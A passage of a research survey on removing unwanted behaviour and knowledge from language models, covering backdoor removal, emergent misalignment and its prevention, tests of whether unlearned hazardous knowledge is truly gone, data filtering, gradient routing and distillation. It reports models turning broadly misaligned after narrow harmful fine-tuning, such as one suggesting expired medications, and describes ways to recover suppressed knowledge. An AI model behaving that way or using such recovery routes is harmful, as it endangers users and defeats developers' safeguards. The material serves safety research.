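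The training also reduced general ability by a fair amount, partly because it used high learning rates and text from a different family of models. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* reports that adding some of the backdoored model's own outputs to the training data gave a better trade-off between removing the behaviour and keeping abilities.

According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), earlier researchers found that fine-tuning alone or deleting neurons alone may fail against sophisticated backdoors, but combining the two can weaken or remove some of them. Backdoors in agents that use software tools can survive fine-tuning on trustworthy data.

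### Emergent misalignment

Some unwanted behaviour has no trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. One answered "Hey, I feel bored" by suggesting expired medications. This spread from a narrow task to general behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

Retraining often reverses misalignment caused by harmful training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that a small amount of harmless data was enough, even when it was unrelated to safety. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that misalignment dropped steeply when models were retrained on harmless data, however long the harmful training had lasted.

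Part of this apparent ease may come from the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that misalignment vanished after a few good examples, then traced most of the effect to differences in answer length. Once answer lengths were evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Measurement is another source of doubt. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same outputs, and that the usual score can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

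Whether retraining works can also depend on what the harmful data damaged. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) retrained models on a skill that some of the harmful datasets had weakened. This reduced misalignment caused by training on unpopular opinions or risky financial advice, which had both weakened the skill, but not misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice, which had improved it.

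He and colleagues tested how well the reversal lasts. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. They also proposed a variant called PEARL. Earlier research suggested that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has already started to misbehave tends to continue. PEARL therefore starts some answers with a saved bad answer, cut off at a random point, and rewards the model for recovering.

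The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers first suppressed each behaviour, then tried to bring it back with 2,000 examples of hint-following or 18,000 of insecure code.

| Method | Follows wrong hints | After retraining | Broad misalignment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 70.3% | – | 29.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
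| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | Under 2% |

PEARL did best in both cases, and its advantage was larger for broad misalignment, where nobody could write training examples aimed at a particular cue. It scored 53.3% on unrelated exam questions, compared with 55.2% for the original model. On Qwen3-4B, though, ordinary fine-tuning was more resistant than PEARL to retraining on 2,000 examples of hint-following. None of these figures proves that a behaviour had survived in the weights, because a model that had never followed hints would also learn to do so from 2,000 examples.

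Harmless training can weaken suppression too. After training on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning, hint-following rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the fine-tuned model and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the PEARL model, while broad misalignment hardly changed.

### Penalties that prevent it

A developer who expects emergent misalignment can try to prevent it while the model learns its new task. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to do this on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, trained on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice.

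The table averages results over those four datasets. "Narrow task" is the share of answers in the trained subject that showed the trained behaviour. The researchers wanted this to stay high, since a defence should not stop a model from learning the task it is trained on. The last column shows results on a separate, harmless task, algebra in which the symbols for operations such as addition and division have swapped meanings.

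| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow task | Swapped algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% |
| Output matching | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Activation matching | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| Selected safety data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% |

Output matching prevented most of the misalignment but nearly halved learning of the narrow task and stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra at all. Because the penalty applied to the training text itself, it directly opposed learning any task that requires answers very different from the original model's. It did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew (44.6% with the penalty, 41.6% without). Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that a little further training without the penalty lets the misalignment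 spread.

The persona vector is a direction in the hidden states that separates "evil" answers from helpful ones. The developer adds it during training, so that the weights do not have to move in that direction to fit the bad data, and removes it afterwards. This worked well in fine-tuning but badly in reinforcement learning. On school mathematics, reinforcement learning without the vector raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the vector at the same strength as in the table, accuracy fell to 38.3%. An inoculation prompt, which describes the model as a malicious assistant during training, works on a similar principle.

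The best overall defence was to mix in 5% more data, consisting of good answers to which misaligned models assign a much lower probability than an aligned model does. This barely reduced the intended learning, but the model gave incoherent answers more often than it did with output matching or the persona vector.

Activation matching had no effect, perhaps because it constrained all features of the hidden state equally. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty on only the few features that control misalignment. The penalty reduced misalignment by up to 95% without hurting the new task, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a hard constraint, which removes the forbidden direction entirely, still held after a second pass through the data. Editing the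 weights afterwards did not remove the disposition.

### What EWC might add

No published study appears to test EWC against emergent misalignment itself. Whether it would work depends partly on what causes the misalignment, which researchers still dispute. EWC should help if the cause is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. Kaczér and colleagues consider such forgetting a partial explanation, because even harmless fine-tuning causes a little misalignment.

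Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, support a different account, in which fine-tuning strengthens features for deceptive or manipulative characters that the model learned in pretraining. Strengthening such features in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering misaligned models the other way returned them almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source of the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds evidence of a common mechanism. In three separately trained models, three of the five most important attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) occupied the same positions.

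The persona account gives less reason to expect weight penalties to work. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which broad misalignment required a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment did. A uniform penalty favours small changes, so it could push a model towards broad misalignment. EWC might avoid this if its Fisher values were computed from good answers on many subjects, because broad changes in behaviour would then carry a high penalty.

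*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives some theoretical support for that choice of data. It shows that, for small updates, the loss of a safety skill depends mostly on how far the weights move along directions with high Fisher information, measured on examples of that skill. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) applies this idea by splitting each update into a part that affects safety and a part that learns the new task, then putting a Fisher-based penalty on the safety part. EWC would still hinder new learning because each weight serves many concepts, as *From Weights to Features* (2026) points out.

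The closest experiments concern models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, which fine-tuning can also weaken. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports tests of EWC and other continual-learning methods on three language models as they learned mathematics, sentiment classification or coding. The methods preserved safety even when some of the training data was harmful. DER, which replays stored examples, balanced safety and usefulness better than EWC and the other methods did.

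Stopping training earlier may make a penalty unnecessary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually master the new task before they become broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping at that point avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. This requires developers to save versions of the model during training and test each one on subjects that the training data does not cover. Where developers could not inspect intermediate versions, a lower learning rate eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

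## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone or hidden

A low score on the forget set can mean that the model has lost the target knowledge, but it can also mean that the model refuses to answer, answers in a format the test can't grade, or no longer produces sensible text.

An early example is the "Who's Harry Potter" model of 2023, which Eldan and Russinovich trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It did well on their own "familiarity" measure. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) confirmed that result, but with a wider set of tests they could reliably extract above-baseline amounts of knowledge about the books.

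A model may behave exactly as it should and still contain the knowledge that was meant to be removed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested this with an "oracle", a model that had never seen the data to be forgotten. The researchers trained a second model, which had seen the data, to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they then taught both models the unwanted skill, the copy learned it much faster, so its weights still held information that did not show in its outputs.

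No number of wrong answers can prove that knowledge is absent, although a correct answer can be good evidence that it is present if the test did not supply the answer.

### Answer probabilities

Multiple-choice tests usually record which letter a model picks, so if unlearning has disrupted only the model's ability to reply with a letter, the score drops to chance even though the knowledge is untouched. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) scored eight unlearning methods both by the letter the model wrote and by the probabilities it gave to the four letters. Some of the models had low accuracy because they answered in the wrong format.

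A test can also drop the letters and compare the probabilities of the answers themselves. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ with $T$ tokens, the score is

$$s(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a model refuses a question 99% of the time, gives the right answer one time in a thousand, and gives each wrong answer one time in a hundred thousand. The right answer will almost never appear, but it is still a hundred times as likely as any wrong one, so something in the weights must still distinguish it.

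A model that had never learned the subject could still score above 25%, because the right option may be the only one that fits the grammar of the question, or may sound more technical than the others. Answer length also affects the scores, since every extra token lowers the sum. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that never learned the subject, which exists for TOFU but not for WMDP. A high rank also shows only that the model can recognise the right answer among four, which is easier than explaining it.

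### Rephrased questions

Rephrasing the question is the most practical of the tests because any user can do it without access to the weights, but a correct answer does not always show that the model still stored the fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that models can infer an erased fact from related ones, even from facts they hold with low confidence. For example, a model that has lost a composer's nationality might infer it from his birthplace. Such inference can still expose private details that someone wanted deleted, even though the unlearning algorithm may have removed the stored facts as intended.

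*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark scores with what persistent questioning could recover. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on TOFU's invented authors and applied six unlearning methods to it. NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO change the weights. AltPO penalises the original answers, as NPO does, and also rewards plausible alternatives. The other two methods leave the weights unchanged and add to the prompt. SPUL adds learned vectors, and ICUL adds worked examples that include a wrong answer.

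For the four methods that change the weights, a second language model then used eight styles to rewrite 40 questions about two forgotten authors, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Forget quality in the table is the p-value itself, so 1 is ideal.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
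|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |

SimNPO's forget quality was almost perfect, but its recovery rate was only about 13 points below that of the model with no unlearning. In one case, the SimNPO model reproduced word for word the birthplace of an author it had been trained to forget.

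The recovery rates are probably too high, though. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a made-up answer as a leak. One of these answers said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and it scored 0.739. A model never trained on these authors would also produce made-up answers, so it might have a substantial recovery rate too. The study doesn't report that rate, and without it we can't tell how much of the 72.8% is real recovery.

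The two columns of scores also measure different things. Forget quality depends on the probability the model assigns to right answers relative to wrong ones across the whole forget set, not on the text it generates. Part of the gap may therefore come from the benchmark's metric and would appear even with plain questions.

Recovery rates varied widely with the style of question. They were lowest for multiple-choice versions, at 45% to 70%, and reached 82.5% to 90% for the most effective styles. This supports the warning in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) that multiple-choice tests such as WMDP can obscure what a model writes when it answers freely.

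Plain translations of the questions into seven languages recovered very little, with 33 leaks in 1,116 attempts. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than it appears, because the researchers counted a leak when a reply shared enough words with the reference answer and had not checked that threshold against human judgement. They also give no figure for the original model on the same questions.

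### Internal activations

A probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state, can test for the target without relying on the model's output. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that many leading methods leave a network's hidden features almost as useful for telling the forgotten classes apart as before. The methods mainly change the match between those features and the final layer, which turns them into an answer. The result resembles the "hiding" baseline in Golatkar and colleagues' experiment, which deleted a class from the output layer and left the rest of the network unchanged.

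*Suppression is not Deletion* tested models that write code, after unlearning meant to make them forget outdated functions in software libraries. The four unlearning methods included a task vector weighted by Fisher information. Probes could still distinguish outdated functions from current ones.

A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it. The probe may also have learned the distinction from its own training examples. For example, a network trained only on other animals will have features for fur, ears and legs, and a probe could use these to separate cats from dogs even though the network has never seen either. Researchers therefore need to run the same probe on a network that never learned the target and count only the difference between the two results.

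Changing the activations and watching the output gives stronger evidence, because it shows whether the information can affect an answer. But a failed attempt rules out only one way the knowledge could be hidden. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether unlearned models were merely refusing to answer questions about biology. In the one model where the researcher could isolate refusal cleanly, removing it cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0% but did not recover the knowledge. The knowledge might have been gone, or something other than refusal might have been blocking it. Some of the other models were too damaged to test.

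### Relearning

A relearning test trains the model briefly on the target and measures how quickly it returns. If a model that never had the target needs $n_0$ steps to reach some level of accuracy, and the unlearned model needs $n_u$, then the saving is

$$1-\frac{n_u}{n_0}.$$

If the target was truly removed, the saving should be about zero. If the unlearned model needs 10 steps to learn the target again and the comparison model needs 100, the saving is 90%, and much of the target was probably still in the weights.

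Without the comparison model, the test is easy to misread, because training on the target teaches it to the model. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues object that some tests put a lot of new information into the model and then treat its answers as evidence of what it already knew. The same objection applies to prompts that contain hints. They also found that results vary from one task to another, so a method that fails one test may pass the next. Some well-known failures of unlearning are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, though this does not show that unlearning works.

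Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already avoided most of this problem. They split the forgotten facts into two groups so that nobody could infer the facts in one group from those in the other. They then retrained the unlearned model on the first group and tested it on the second. The retraining could not have taught the model the second group, so any improvement on the second had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

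The researchers used four datasets. Three covered facts the models had learned in pretraining, and the fourth contained invented people with random years of birth, which the models first learned through fine-tuning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* lists the unlearning methods used, including GradDiff, RMU and training on every wrong option of each multiple-choice question.

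For facts from pretraining, accuracy on the second group returned to at least 88% of its original level with every method tested. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because accuracy includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scored 50% before unlearning and 44% after recovery would have regained 88% of its accuracy but only 76% of its margin above chance. Even so, a model without the knowledge could not recover nearly that much.

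Unlearning looked more robust when the facts came from fine-tuning, which is another reason for caution about results on TOFU.

A positive result on this test is the clearest evidence of suppression available, but it shows what someone with access to the weights could recover, not what a user could get by prompting. A negative result is harder to interpret, because a different training recipe might have recovered the knowledge, or the unlearning might have damaged the model so much that it could no longer learn normally. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that the field has no standard procedure that reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting.

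### Two ways to hide an answer

Relearning shows that knowledge has survived but not how it was hidden. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked for the mechanism by comparing the neurons of publicly available unlearned models with those of the originals. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

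Researchers tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP's computer security questions. On the standard test, accuracy had dropped towards chance, according to the news site Infobae. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

In the first of the two patterns, unlearning works like a backdoor triggered by the topic. Certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on text about computer security, and stay weak on other text. Their output is noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. An informal study from 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already described RMU in much the same way. It found that RMU floods the hidden state with "junk" on hazardous text, and that removing the junk mostly restored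 the model's coherence.

The methods that look best on the standard test follow this pattern, partly because of how the test is designed. Developers train the model on one collection of texts, then test it on questions about facts that those texts may not contain. A method that erased only the facts in the texts would score poorly because it would leave the other facts intact, while noise triggered by the whole topic affects both. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap therefore suggest that a method that truly erased information might not do well on today's tests.

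The second pattern is late suppression, which the study found in gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to withstand further training. The model seems to compute the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. If the middle layers raise the answer's score by 6 and the last few lower it by 7, for example, the knowledge appears to be gone. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, the suppression comes from neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made them 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times with TAR. Because these neurons are not specific to the unlearned material, the damage also spreads to harmless text.

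Shone and Dunlap tested both explanations by partly undoing the changes. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in some models, restoring a few dozen to their original state was enough to make suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the result does not come from weakening the unlearning in general.

The answer-probability test can miss hidden knowledge. After unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer ranked first only 32% to 47% of the time. When the researchers cancelled a single shift that unlearning had introduced into the hidden states, the figure rose to between 72% and 84%. Most of the knowledge was still there, but these models probably weren't among the 14, since the right answer had ranked first on fewer than half of the questions. The other nine models should therefore not count as cases of successful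 removal.

The study covered open models, not Anthropic's commercial systems, and did not test whether anyone could use the recovered knowledge in a real attack. It is also unclear how often the right answer would rank first in a model that had never learned the subject. Inc. Russia adds that the results apply to the methods tested and do not prove that removal is impossible.

### Whether suppression is enough

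A company that wants its chatbot to stop explaining how to break into computers may not care what remains in the weights, as long as users cannot change them. 凤凰网 grants that blocking dangerous answers has some value, but compares it to putting a gate in front of a warehouse that is still full.

Some evidence supports relying on the gate. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* found that RMU and TAR held up against reworded questions about biology, while ELM did not. The studies of neurons suggest that RMU and TAR only hide knowledge, so hidden knowledge can be hard to recover through prompts. RMU did much worse in the tests by Gupta and colleagues, where it had the highest recovery rate of the four methods. This may be because questions about hazardous biology look different from ordinary questions, which gives RMU's noise a clear trigger, while questions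 about the two authors the model was meant to forget look just like questions about the other 198.

A developer who relies on suppression therefore has to test it on the actual target and against attackers who adapt. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that benchmarks such as TOFU, MUSE and WMDP use fixed questions, while an attacker who knows the unlearning method can search for its weak points.

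Users may also be able to change the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) notes that some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, and that weights can leak. It therefore tests eight unlearning methods with attacks on the weights as well as with prompts.

Suppression can even fail by accident. Developers often compress a model before release by storing each weight with fewer digits. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites a 2024 finding that compression to 4 bits per weight brings back a substantial share of the forgotten knowledge. Rounding could explain this. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.52 and an unlearned weight of 0.54 both become 0.5, which erases the change made by unlearning. EWC and other penalties that keep weights close to their old values make this more likely, so a method that protects general performance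 well may be easier to undo. Developers should at least repeat the tests on the compressed version users will receive.

Even reliable suppression does not meet a requirement to delete data. Inc. Russia notes that companies that train models on internal documents may be required to delete trade secrets, personal data or material whose licence has expired.

Where suppression is acceptable, simpler tools are an alternative to unlearning. A separate filter that screens questions and answers leaves the weights unchanged, so the model loses no knowledge. Unlearning that adds noise when a topic comes up is in effect a filter built into the network, where it is harder to inspect and update. To justify the damage it does to general performance, it would have to block more dangerous answers than a separate filter, or fewer harmless ones.

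## Alternatives to editing a finished network

Ordinary unlearning mostly hides knowledge, so developers who control training may prefer to leave out the relevant text, or to confine what the network learns from it to weights they can delete later. If the model already exists, they can unlearn as usual and then train a new network to copy the edited one.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter text about a subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The hard part is finding the relevant text among hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined a filter that needs little computation with a more careful one to remove text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights.

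1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on risky biology, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms that were typical of those papers.
2. A text search looked for these terms in every document. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need further review.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those it scored as risky.

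The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weak version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, where it dropped 5.0% of the documents instead of 9.4%. In a test on varied text, the search caught 98% of the risky documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, even with the classifier in both stages.

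The first two columns show accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. The model saw all four options in the first column and scored each answer separately in the second. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Training data | Hazardous, options shown | Hazardous, scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
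| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters brought the model close to chance when it could not compare the options. Its higher scores with the options visible may come partly from clues in their wording. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark. The researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remained.

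The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on risky biology text more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training, in tests by O'Brien and colleagues that ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods, Circuit Breakers, but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. An attacker could train for longer, but the researchers expect good data to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

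Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a paper's abstract along with a question about it, the filtered models answered well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A company that hosts its own model could take advantage of this weakness by giving vetted users access to a database of the missing information.

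### Giving knowledge its own weights

Removing a behaviour does the least damage when the behaviour is stored in its own weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that sets up such weights during training. The network trains on all the text, but for selected text the developer blocks the gradient to most of the weights, so that only a designated part of the network learns from it. The developer deletes that part after training.

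*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the simplest version to follow. SGTM reserves a small removable part of every layer. In one experiment, this part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. All the other weights are general.

| Training text | Weights used to predict | Weights updated |
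|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | All | Removable only |
| Labelled as safe | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on safe text gets the general weights to work without the removable part, so setting that part to zero later does little damage. Cloud and colleagues did not include this step when they routed 20 virology-related words in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the designated neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.93 to 4.86, and repairing the damage took 32 steps of further training. After the repair and a brief attempt to relearn virology from two documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology text, compared with 0.03 on web text.

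Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, aiming to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared it with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. SGTM needed 5% to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

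The researchers then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model whose biology knowledge had never been removed. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 after the weak filter, and 350 after either SGTM or the strict filter. SGTM's slightly weaker general performance may have slowed its relearning a little. The SGTM model and a weakly filtered model stopped early at the same general performance relearned similarly in the later stages.

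### Text with missing or wrong labels

If a filter misses a document about the target, the network learns from it as usual, but gradient routing can still send much of that learning to the removable part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state, that number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

A calculation shows how absorption could work. Suppose a prediction is $u+v$, where the general weights contribute $u$, the removable weights contribute $v$, and the right answer is 1. Training on labelled text has already raised $v$ to 0.9, while $u$ is still 0. When the network then trains on an unlabelled document on the same subject, the remaining error is 0.1. If both parts learn at the same rate until the error is gone, they end at $u=0.05$ and $v=0.95$, and deleting the removable part leaves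 a prediction of 0.05. In a network with no removable part, training on the same document would have raised $u$ to 1.

Shilov and colleagues measured the leak with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, all of which a filter would have let through. After deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked a smaller share, though the largest had only 64 million weights. SGTM also impaired the retained abilities more than it had on Wikipedia. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

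Absorption does not help with target text mislabelled as safe, because SGTM switches off the removable part for such text and the general weights learn all of it. Doubtful text is therefore better left unlabelled. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers labelled only 10% of the non-biology articles as safe. The opposite mistake, labelling harmless text as the target, puts useful knowledge in the part that the developer will delete.

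### Modules that developers can switch off

SGTM produces two versions of a model, one with the removable part and one without it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), came out of a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. It adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. Training then depends on the text:

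- On virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, while the general weights learn from it only some of the time, with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment.
- On general text, the general weights predict and learn. One time in five, a randomly chosen module joins in, so that general performance does not depend on which modules are switched on.
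- On unlabelled text, the general weights and all the modules predict and learn.

Switching off the virology module removes what it learned and leaves the other modules in place. The researchers scored the resulting model against an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts a given kind of text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The table shows a test on children's stories, with four story topics as the sensitive subjects. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on the forget set.

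| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, while retraining undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. The scores for removed topics are high because children's stories are so similar that a model can predict most of a story on an unfamiliar topic.

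Raising the probability that general weights learn from sensitive text preserves more of the topics meant to be kept, but makes removal of the others less effective. In the same test, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the score on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04 and the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

The main experiment used an 800-million-weight model and modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module added 49 million weights. GRAM again matched filtering, including after an attempt to restore the removed subjects. That attempt used only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is weak evidence of how GRAM would fare against a determined attacker. GRAM more clearly reduces the number of training runs. Filtering needed five runs to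 produce five versions of the model, while one GRAM run can produce 16, because each of the four modules can be on or off.

A developer can also train a model on general text alone, then add a separate LoRA correction for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, this worked about as well as GRAM, but the LoRA corrections interfered with each other when several were active, unlike GRAM's modules. GRAM also did better when the researchers hid half of the labels. Removed subjects then scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA, although GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering on general text (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss the documents that are hardest to recognise, which could weaken absorption.

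Models with a module removed predicted text on the removed subjects less well than ordinary models of the same size, and this gap widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models with a module removed still predicted this text better than smaller ones did.

No production model uses GRAM, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company is not sure any ever will. GRAM would complicate an already difficult training process, and nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The results all measure how well a model predicts text, which may not reflect how much it could help with a real task.

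### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the student is a network that already has the target knowledge, it can still relearn that knowledge quickly after distillation from a teacher that lacks it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* repeated that experiment with a student that started from random weights, and this student learned the knowledge about as slowly as the teacher did.

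The two students behaved almost identically, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Distillation trains a student only to match the teacher's outputs. A student that starts as a trained network can do this by suppressing what it has already learned about the target, and nothing in the loss pushes it to erase that knowledge. A randomly initialised student starts without that knowledge and learns little of it from a teacher whose outputs never show it.

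This suggests first suppressing the target with an ordinary unlearning method, then training a fresh network to match the unlearned model on unlabelled training text. The researchers tested this on a 100-million-weight model that had to lose Korean but keep English, and a 300-million-weight model that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. They then retrained each model on the lost skill at ten different learning rates and used the fastest recovery as the measure. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and sometimes almost as slowly as filtered models.

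The result depends on the teacher. RMU did worst on arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of those it was meant to keep. With MaxEnt, the figures were 1.3% and 80%. The student can learn any target behaviour the teacher still shows, and it also loses abilities that unlearning accidentally damaged in the teacher.

Training a fresh network costs about as much as retraining, so the researchers also tried a partial reset, which they call UNDO. It starts the student from

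$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to destroy and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a little noise. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained skills. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower and the repair longer. On Korean, $\alpha=0.2$ already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

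At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The true reduction in compute is probably smaller, because the researchers measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher, which by the usual estimate adds about a third to the step's compute.

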